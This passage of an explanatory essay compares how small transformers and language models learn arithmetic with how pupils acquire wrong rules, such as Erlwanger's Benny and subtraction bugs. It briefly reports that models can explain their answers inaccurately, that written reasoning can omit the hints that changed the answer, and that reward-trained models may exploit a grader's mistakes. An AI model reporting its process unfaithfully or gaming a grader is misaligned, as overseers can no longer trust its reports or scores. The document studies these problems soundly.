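In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on reversed addition with up to 16 digits, along with two easier tasks with up to 32 digits: adding each column while ignoring carries, and marking where carries occur. Models trained only on addition failed beyond 16 digits. With the two extra tasks, the best models could add considerably longer numbers, often up to 32 digits.

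The extra tasks are the two parts of addition. The models were trained on the parts at 32 digits and on combining them at up to 16 digits, and could then combine them at greater lengths. Exposure to longer text alone doesn't explain the improvement, because training on copying the first of two long numbers didn't help.

However, the effect was unreliable. Cai and colleagues trained five models that differed only in their random starting weights, and some were much better than others at addition problems longer than those in training. The transfer worked best when neither task was more than twice as long as the other.

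### Showing the model every step

Papazov and colleagues got much further by giving the learner a record of a program adding two numbers on a grid. The program reads one square at a time, writes a symbol and moves to a neighboring square. The record includes everything the program reads and does but not its internal state, so the learner has to work out what to remember.

The learner was a small network with a fixed-size memory, rather than a transformer. It trained on 225 decimal sums with at most three digits. The best model made no errors in any test up to 2,450 digits, where the computer ran out of memory. A sum of that length takes about 12 million steps. A model that made one error per million steps would complete the sum correctly in only about six of every million attempts, so this model had almost certainly learned the rule.

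This is close to a practical test of Suppes's first theorem, because the learner gets the correct response at every step and the task needs only a fixed number of states. The researchers also gave the network's memory as many dimensions as the program had states, a hint that language models don't get.

Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, studied state-space models, which compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. They proved that without a tool, such a model eventually fails on tasks whose range of possible answers keeps growing, because a fixed memory can distinguish only a limited number of answers. They then gave the models a tool that moves pointers through the problem and reads the digits at those positions. This tool addresses what Suppes considered the main weakness of his adding machine, which was that it did not account for how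 a child finds the next digits on the page.

Mamba, a state-space model, learned addition from worked examples that had up to five digits and included the pointer moves. It could then add 1,000-digit numbers without error. Transformers trained on the same examples failed on sums much longer than those in training.

In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) arranged binary multiplication on a grid so that each step involves only neighboring squares, and trained a 321-parameter network on single steps.

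| Learner | Task | Longest in training | Longer test | Correct (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papazov's network | Decimal addition | 3 digits | 2,450 digits | 100 |
| Papazov's network | Decimal multiplication | 5 digits | 180 digits | 100 |
| Mamba with pointers | Decimal addition | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 100 |
| Mamba with pointers | Multiplying by one digit | 10 digits | 1,000 digits | 100 |
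| Pythia (a transformer) with pointers | Multiplying by one digit | 10 digits | 20 digits | 79 |
| Wei's grid network | Binary multiplication | 6 digits | 4,096 digits | 100 |

Wei also trained transformers and other networks on the same single steps. All learned to predict the next step perfectly, but their accuracy fell to zero on longer problems, where they had to apply their own steps repeatedly on a larger grid. Skill at single steps was not enough, as with the models that He and colleagues rewarded for single operations.

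Transformers that learn from written steps can also have trouble with longer problems. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained such transformers on networks of up to 32 linked calculations and tested them on networks of up to 128. Accuracy fell rapidly above 32. A redesigned transformer, which reused the same layers more times on larger problems and could correct its errors, gave perfect results on problems several times larger than those in training.

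None of these methods uses reward. The successful models in the table learned from the steps of a procedure that somebody had already written, and those steps provide far more information than a final score.

### Training on the model's own answers

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, came closer to reward training. They gave a small transformer correct answers only for short problems and then had it teach itself longer ones. For reversed addition, the procedure was:

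1. Train the model on two million correct sums with up to 16 digits.
2. Have it answer 50,000 sums with 17 digits.
3. Train it on those answers along with the earlier examples.
4. Repeat with 18 digits, then 19, and so on.

This is a kind of shaping. A model that has mastered 16 digits can usually manage 17, so it can already meet each new standard fairly often.

Without a filter, the model's answers to ordinary addition problems got worse after a few rounds because it was learning from its own mistakes. Many of the wrong answers were missing digits, so Lee and colleagues threw out answers much shorter than the longest in the same batch. For multiplication with written steps, they also trained five models from different random starts and kept an answer only if at least four gave it. On five-digit by six-digit problems, the models averaged 31 percent correct, but 93.3 percent of the kept answers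 were correct.

| Task | Correct answers given up to | Later performance | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed addition | 16 digits | Nearly perfect at 100 digits | None |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | Over 98 percent at 70 digits | Length |
| Multiplication | 5 by 5 digits | Perfect at 10 by 10 digits | Length and agreement |

The filter works like a reward of 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest, as in rejection fine-tuning. But it doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so five models that made the same mistake would reinforce it.

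Mistakes that pass the filter can persist. When the model trained on wrong answers to 19-digit sums, it became less accurate on those particular sums in later rounds. Enough of these errors lower accuracy at the next length, which produces more errors, until performance collapses. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. By the twentieth round, the model could tolerate many more wrong answers than in the fifth.

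They also tried checking answers directly on a maze task, where the model writes a path to a goal. Checking that every move was legal worked much better than checking only that the path reached the goal. This supports giving feedback on each step, at least where a program can check it.

By the end of training, the model had practiced sums of almost every length up to 100 digits, so it did not generalize from 16 digits to 100 in one step. It might have learned each length separately. But after later rounds of training, it could handle more lengths beyond the latest one it had practiced than after earlier ones, which suggests that it was getting closer to a general rule.

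Because the model could solve increasingly longer problems than those it had trained on, Lee and colleagues added several lengths at a time, which cut the number of rounds needed for ten-digit multiplication from 41 to 19. In faster training on addition and copying, they decided how far to extend the problem length by measuring the model's accuracy on test problems, which requires knowing the correct answers.

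### Longer puzzles and new expressions

Park and colleagues used actual reward and tested longer problems separately from new combinations. Their task was Countdown, the number puzzle from Yuan's experiments, and the model had to use every number once. Given the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, for example, it could write 2 × 2 × 3 + 4.

Qwen2.5 models were trained with GRPO on puzzles of three or four numbers. The reward was 0.9 for a correct expression and 0.1 for the right format. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved within 32 attempts.

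| Model size | 3 numbers (trained) | 4 numbers (trained) | 5 numbers (new) | 6 numbers (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 100 | 94 | 68 | 41 |
| 3 billion | 100 | 95 | 68 | 45 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 98 | 75 | 45 |

Countdown has no short fixed procedure like column addition, so the models have to search. The decline therefore doesn't show that they lacked a rule. Four numbers can be combined in 7,680 ways and six in about 31 million, counting every order of the numbers, choice of operations and placement of brackets. The models extended their training substantially by solving over 40 percent of the six-number puzzles within 32 attempts.

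Park and colleagues tested new combinations at a familiar length by removing from training every puzzle built on the pattern A/B + C, including its four-number versions. The untrained model could write such expressions but very rarely did so where they were correct. After being rewarded on other patterns, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use the missing ones, starting with the three-number pattern. Reward had made it better at choosing a combination it had never been rewarded for, as with Yuan's string functions.

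Some patterns remained harder than others. To make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, we can write 8/(3 − 8/3). This expression is right-heavy, because one number comes before the main division sign and three come after it. The model has to write "8/" before it has worked out the divisor. The next table shows how often final expressions of each shape were correct when the main operation was division.

| Shape | 1.5 billion (percent) | 3 billion (percent) | 7 billion (percent) |
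|---|---|---|---|
| Three numbers ÷ one | 77 | 77 | 83 |
| Two ÷ two | 88 | 85 | 91 |
| One ÷ three | 61 | 76 | 80 |

Models of every size solved balanced expressions most reliably and right-heavy division least reliably, though right-heavy division lagged by much less in the larger models. With subtraction, the largest model was slightly better at right-heavy expressions than at left-heavy ones, so the weakness on right-heavy expressions depends on the operation and the size of the model.

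Park and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the need to look ahead. Ordinary addition has a similar problem, since the model must write the first digit before writing anything about the carries that determine it. In a controlled comparison, supervised fine-tuning produced a different order of learning, so some of the pattern seems to come from reward-based training.

### Slips or a missing rule

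A model that knows a rule but sometimes slips should lose accuracy gradually as problems get longer, as in Suppes's error formula. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve *p*^*H* = *s* to find the length *H* that a model with accuracy *p* per step can complete with probability *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*)

With *s* at 50 percent, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right can complete about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9 percent right can complete about 693. Raising per-step accuracy by 0.9 percentage points therefore lets the model handle problems about ten times as long.

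Lee's experiment found over 98 percent accuracy on 70-digit sums, which is consistent with a system that knows the rule and makes fewer than one slip in about 3,000 digits. Pythia, the transformer with pointers, scored 79 percent at 20 digits. With a constant slip rate, it would have scored about 62 percent at 40 digits and 31 percent at 100, but it scored 5 percent or less at every longer length tested.

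Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which the model doesn't have to discover any rule. The prompt lists words with a whole number for each, such as 37 or −12. On each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn would have given it an 86 percent chance.

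The models' accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't automatically count against later turns. They rewrote the record of earlier turns to test two explanations for the decline other than the models lacking the rule.

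With a completely correct record, some models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the text did some harm, but models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the researchers put more mistakes into the record, even in the largest of these models. A model that mainly predicts likely text may continue a series of errors with another error.

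Qwen3 models trained, partly through reinforcement learning, to reason in writing before they answer didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reward may have trained them more to reach the right result than to continue the text, but they also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers. Removing the earlier turns helped other models too, so reward may not be the main reason.

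These tests help separate several kinds of failure that look alike in a final score:

| What happens as the problem gets longer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy per step stays constant | The model has the rule and slips occasionally |
| Accuracy per step falls, but recovers when the earlier results are corrected | The model's own mistakes lead to more mistakes |
| Accuracy per step falls gradually even with correct earlier results | The model has trouble with long text |
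| Accuracy collapses just beyond the trained length or in a new layout | The model learned a rule tied to its training problems |

Shintani's model belongs in the last row. More practice at single steps can reduce slips, but a model whose rule works only at familiar lengths needs training that makes it treat new positions like old ones.

### Small models and current systems

Most of the models in these experiments were small. Lee and colleagues' main model had 14 million parameters, and Park and colleagues' largest had seven billion. Larger models often did better. In Lee's experiments, a pretrained Llama model with three billion parameters extended reversed addition to longer problems than one with one billion did. Cai and colleagues found that the longer a language model had been pretrained, the better it extended addition to longer problems, although it could hardly do reversed addition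 before fine-tuning.

Sinha and colleagues also tested how many numbers the leading models of 2025 could add in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models could add no more than six. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its error rate would be about one in 10,000 steps.

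Systems have advanced considerably since then. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, developed FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark whose Tier 4 consists of 43 exceptionally difficult problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September 2026 announcement of that model, reports a score of 98 percent on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *AI in math* also lists the model as setting a record on the group's combined index of mathematical ability.

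A system that can write and run code doesn't need to add thousand-digit numbers without it, and FrontierMath doesn't test whether a model can. The failures of small transformers show what particular training methods left out but don't set a limit on what current systems can do.

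## Right answers reached by wrong rules

Shintani's tiny transformer got most two-digit sums right with a rule that failed when the layout changed. Pupils can rely on such rules for years. Erlwanger (1973), in *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, describes a twelve-year-old who thought that .3 + .4 was .07, although his teacher regarded him as one of her best mathematics pupils.

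Benny's sixth-grade class used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI). Pupils worked alone through an ordered series of objectives, largely in programmed form, and moved on when they scored at least 80 percent on a test. Benny had learned this way since second grade and was among the few pupils who had completed the most units. Erlwanger, who was visiting the class to help struggling pupils, discovered Benny's rules only by asking him to explain his answers.

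To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top and bottom numbers and then decided where to put the point. So 2/10 became 1.2, and 5/10 became 1.5. He also gave 1.5 for both 4/11 and 11/4, and it didn't bother him that different fractions had the same decimal.

His rule for placing the decimal point in a calculation worked better. He treated the digits as whole numbers, counted the decimal places in the problem, and gave his answer the same number of places.

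| Problem | Digits as whole numbers | Decimal places | Benny's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .7 × .5 | 35 | 2 | .35 | .35 |
| 8 × .4 | 32 | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| .3 + .4 | 7 | 2 | .07 | .7 |
| 2 + .8 | 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.8 |

This rule is correct for multiplication, so every product Benny worked out confirmed it. It fails for addition, but on a test of eight products and two sums he would still score 80 percent and move on.

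The answer key listed only one answer per problem, which gave Benny a reason not to doubt his rules when he did get something wrong. He knew that 1/2 and 2/4 are equal, and that the aide who checked his work would mark 2/4 wrong if the key had 1/2. He correctly concluded that a wrong mark could mean he had written a right answer in the wrong form. But he applied this to unequal answers too, and thought that 1.0 and 2 8/10 were two forms of the answer to 2 + .8. When he scored below 80 percent, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to match, which he called "a wild goose chase". The aide returned the work directly to him, so his teacher learned of his mistakes only if he brought them up.

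The rules were also hard to get rid of. Erlwanger visited twice a week for eight weeks and spent much of that time on remedial work. Five weeks later, Benny converted 29/10 and 8/100 correctly but still gave .07 for .3 + .4. He gave .7 for 3/10 + 4/10, and explained that the answers differed because only one of the problems had decimals.

Benny's case alone refutes the assumption that a pupil couldn't get so far in IPI without understanding the earlier work, but it doesn't show how many of his classmates had similar rules, or that he would have done better in an ordinary class. Erlwanger blames the programmed format and the answer key, and he explains convincingly how they kept Benny's rules from being corrected. But he didn't compare Benny with a pupil taught another way, and the children Wertheimer visited had learned a method without understanding it even though a teacher taught them from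 the front of the room.

### How much of a frame a pupil needs

Benny filled in blanks by looking for a pattern, and the exercises often made this easy. One set in the IPI materials began with a model answer, 6 24/100 = 6.24, and continued with items like this:

Write the correct decimal numeral for each mixed fraction. 9 35/100 = 9.__

A pupil who has seen the model can copy 35 into the blank without reading anything else. If we covered the instruction, the first 9 and the 100, which make up 11 of the item's 13 words and numbers, the pupil would probably make no more mistakes than before.

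James Holland, who worked with Skinner at Harvard, turned this idea into a test of whole programs. The *blackout ratio* is the percentage of the material that an experimenter can delete without increasing the error rate. For the item above, it would be about 85 percent. If we change the fraction to 9 5/100, the ratio falls because the pupil now has to look at the 100. A pupil who just copies the 9 and the 5 will write 9.5 instead of 9.05.

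Doran and Holland (1971), in *Eye Movements as a Function of Response Contingencies Measured by Blackout Technique*, tested whether students skip what they don't need. They made two versions of a program that differed only in which words students had to fill in, giving one version a higher blackout ratio. Eighteen undergraduates did half the material in each version while a camera recorded their eye movements. The students looked at fewer places, and for less time, in the version with the higher ratio.

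The measure also helps explain why experiments on written answers produced conflicting results. In 1966 Kemp and Holland calculated blackout ratios for twelve programs used in those experiments. Writing out answers had helped students on programs with low ratios, where they had to read most of the frame to answer.

The blackout test measures how much of a frame learners use, but not whether they use it correctly, so a low ratio doesn't guarantee understanding. Benny, for example, used every digit and both decimal points in .3 + .4 to reach his wrong answer.

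### Subtraction bugs

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton called a consistent wrong procedure a *bug*, after the faults in computer programs. In 1978 they analyzed a 15-item subtraction test taken by 1,325 pupils. According to Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, bugs could account for more than 40 percent of the errors. On more than 20 percent of the answer sheets, every answer exactly matched the output of one of their proposed bugs.

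One common bug occurs when a pupil borrows from zero. In 1300 − 522, the pupil has to borrow for the ones column, but the tens digit is 0. The pupil changes the 0 to 9 and forgets to take 1 from the hundreds. The pupil does the rest correctly (10 − 2 = 8, 9 − 2 = 7, and 13 − 5 = 8) and gets 878 instead of 778. The next table compares this bug with another, in which the pupil always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger.

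| Problem | Correct answer | Borrow-from-zero bug | Smaller-from-larger bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 − 23 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 143 − 28 | 115 | 115 | 125 |
| 1300 − 522 | 778 | 878 | 1222 |

In the sample, 107 pupils had a bug in borrowing from zero. They missed all six problems that required this step and scored 60 percent. A teacher who saw only the score might have given them more practice in subtraction generally, when they needed to learn that one step.

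Reinforcement alone doesn't explain where bugs come from. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) proposes that pupils invent many of them. A pupil who has forgotten or never learned how to borrow from zero reaches a step they can't carry out and improvises to continue. The theory tries to predict which bugs will occur, though Brown and VanLehn acknowledged that its account of what pupils forget or fail to learn was inadequate. Each right answer an improvised step produces could then strengthen that step.

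### How language models add

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined the parts of several language models that matter most when they answer short arithmetic problems without written steps. The researchers found no general procedure such as carrying. The models relied on a small share of their neurons, each of which responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and makes answers that fit it more likely. One neuron might respond when the result lies in a certain range, and another when a number leaves a certain remainder after division. No single pattern determines the answer, but the right answer usually fits the most patterns. When the researchers disabled the neurons for one kind of pattern, the model did worse on problems with that pattern.

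In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the size of the sum, while another finds its last digit, which is 5 whenever a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

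Unlike Benny's rule for adding decimals, this method is valid as long as the estimate is close enough, but it is hard to extend to longer numbers. Two ten-digit numbers have a sum in the billions, and the estimate would still have to fall within a range of ten. A model that adds this way could do very well on short sums and fail on long ones unless it wrote out the steps.

When asked how it had added the numbers, Claude described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. Erlwanger could discover Benny's rules by asking him because Benny described what he really did. A language model's correct explanation may come from its training text rather than from the process that produced the answer. This is a practical case of Suppes's behavioral equivalence, in which two learners give the same answers by different internal steps.

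### Faulty reasoning under outcome reward

A model that writes out its reasoning can also make mistakes and still reach the right answer. Zhenru Zhang and colleagues checked the steps in correct answers from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). About 5 percent of its correct answers to the grade-school problems in GSM8K contained a faulty step, compared with more than 40 percent for the olympiad-level problems in Omni-MATH. Current systems may have much lower rates than this small model, but its rate rose steeply with difficulty.

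An outcome reward can't distinguish these answers from properly reasoned ones. It may still favor sound reasoning on average, as Wen, Liu and colleagues argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). Suppose a share *q* of the model's solutions to a problem are sound. Sound solutions reach the right answer with probability *a*, and unsound ones with probability *b*. The average reward is *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*, and the average reward for a sound solution is higher than this by

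*a* − [*qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*] = (1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*)

Suppose half the solutions use sound reasoning, and each solution earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If sound solutions are right 90% of the time and unsound ones 10%, sound solutions earn 0.4 more than average. If unsound solutions are right 80% of the time, sound ones earn only 0.05 more. If a wrong rule always gives the right answer, as Benny's did for products, sound reasoning has no advantage and reward can't correct the rule.

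Wen and colleagues tested this on AIME competition problems by counting an attempt as correct only if its final answer was right and another model judged its reasoning to be correct. By this measure, a reward-trained model stayed ahead of its starting model even when both had many attempts. When only final answers counted, the starting model tended to catch up, which suggests that some of its extra right answers were lucky.

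Palandye and colleagues' results are less favorable. Outcome reward gave their much smaller model more right answers but less well-formed reasoning, at least on the few problems they checked. Outcome reward may therefore raise or lower the rate of faulty reasoning. Judging by the formula, the effect probably depends heavily on how often faulty reasoning produces right answers on the training problems.

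### Exposing a wrong rule

The most direct remedy is to include problems on which the wrong rule fails. Benny began to doubt his rule for adding decimals when he measured himself and a friend at 157.5 and 145.5 centimeters. He knew the heights added up to 303.0, but his rule gave 30.30. He couldn't explain this as another form of the same answer, and he seemed determined to find out what was wrong.

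A well-chosen problem can also distinguish between many wrong rules. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, list more than twenty wrong answers to 15,300 − 9,522, each produced by a bug or combination of bugs. Tatsuoka, Birenbaum and colleagues, in *Psychometric Approach to Error Analysis on Response Patterns of Achievement Tests*, proposed adaptive tests that would diagnose a pupil's misconception from their errors.

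Wrong rules are difficult to identify because someone has to guess what they might be. Brown and colleagues built a game in which teachers tried to identify a simulated pupil's bug by setting it problems. One team saw that the pupil answered 13 to 17 + 5. After trying similar problems, they decided that whenever a column came to more than 9, the pupil added the two digits of that total. Under this theory, the 12 from 7 + 5 becomes 3, and the answer is 13. The theory also gives 15 for 18 + 6, which matched the pupil's answer. But it gives 51 for 21 + 39, and the pupil answered 15. The answers fit a simpler rule, adding all the digits in the problem (2 + 1 + 3 + 9 = 15). The team's first problems were too similar to the original example to reveal this.

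Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to language models in *MATH-Perturb*. They changed 279 difficult competition problems slightly so that the original solution method no longer worked. Accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points for OpenAI's o1-mini and about 13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Some wrong answers came from applying the old method to the new problem. The changed problems were also harder, so misapplied methods don't account for the whole drop.

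Asking learners to show their steps can reveal a wrong rule that nobody had guessed. Brown and colleagues describe a boy who, when a column added to 10 or more, wrote down the carry digit and left out the units digit. Given a word problem, he correctly decided to add 2,975 and 1,828, but got 3,191. He did the sum on scratch paper, so his teacher saw only the wrong answer and assumed that he had trouble with word problems as well as arithmetic. The scratch paper would have shown that he understood the problem.

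Checking steps takes much more work than checking answers, and Erlwanger spent weeks on one child. For language models, a second model can do the checking. Youliang Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had one grade whole solutions against a marking scheme for each problem, and used the grades as rewards. This reduced unexplained jumps to a correct answer by 71 percent. The share of 2024 AIME problems for which the trained model found at least one properly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7 to 62.6 percent. But the method needs a marking scheme for every problem and a reliable grader, and, as with other process rewards, the trained model may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

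The written steps may also leave out what the model relied on. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models questions with hints to the answer and examined the cases where the hint changed the response. The written steps mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Grading the steps in such cases would improve the written argument but might not change how the model chose its answer.

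Varying the form of the problems makes it harder for a learner to succeed by following a superficial pattern. The choice of problems matters because pupils seem to learn procedures more from examples than from the teacher's explanation, as *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples* (VanLehn, 1985) argues. Brown and VanLehn cite the suggestion that pupils may acquire one known bug, borrowing in every column, from a series of examples in which borrowing was always necessary. Including a few problems that don't need borrowing would remove that pattern. For models, the strongest evidence that variation helps comes from Lake and Baroni's experiment, in which a network learned to combine words after practicing on languages whose words kept changing their meanings.

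Variety is a drawback for a program built on Skinner's principles, because a pupil who can no longer rely on the pattern will make more mistakes at first. The varied problems must also include some that the wrong rule answers incorrectly. Benny could have multiplied hundreds of different decimals without finding any fault in his rule, but a few additions he could check with a ruler made him question it.
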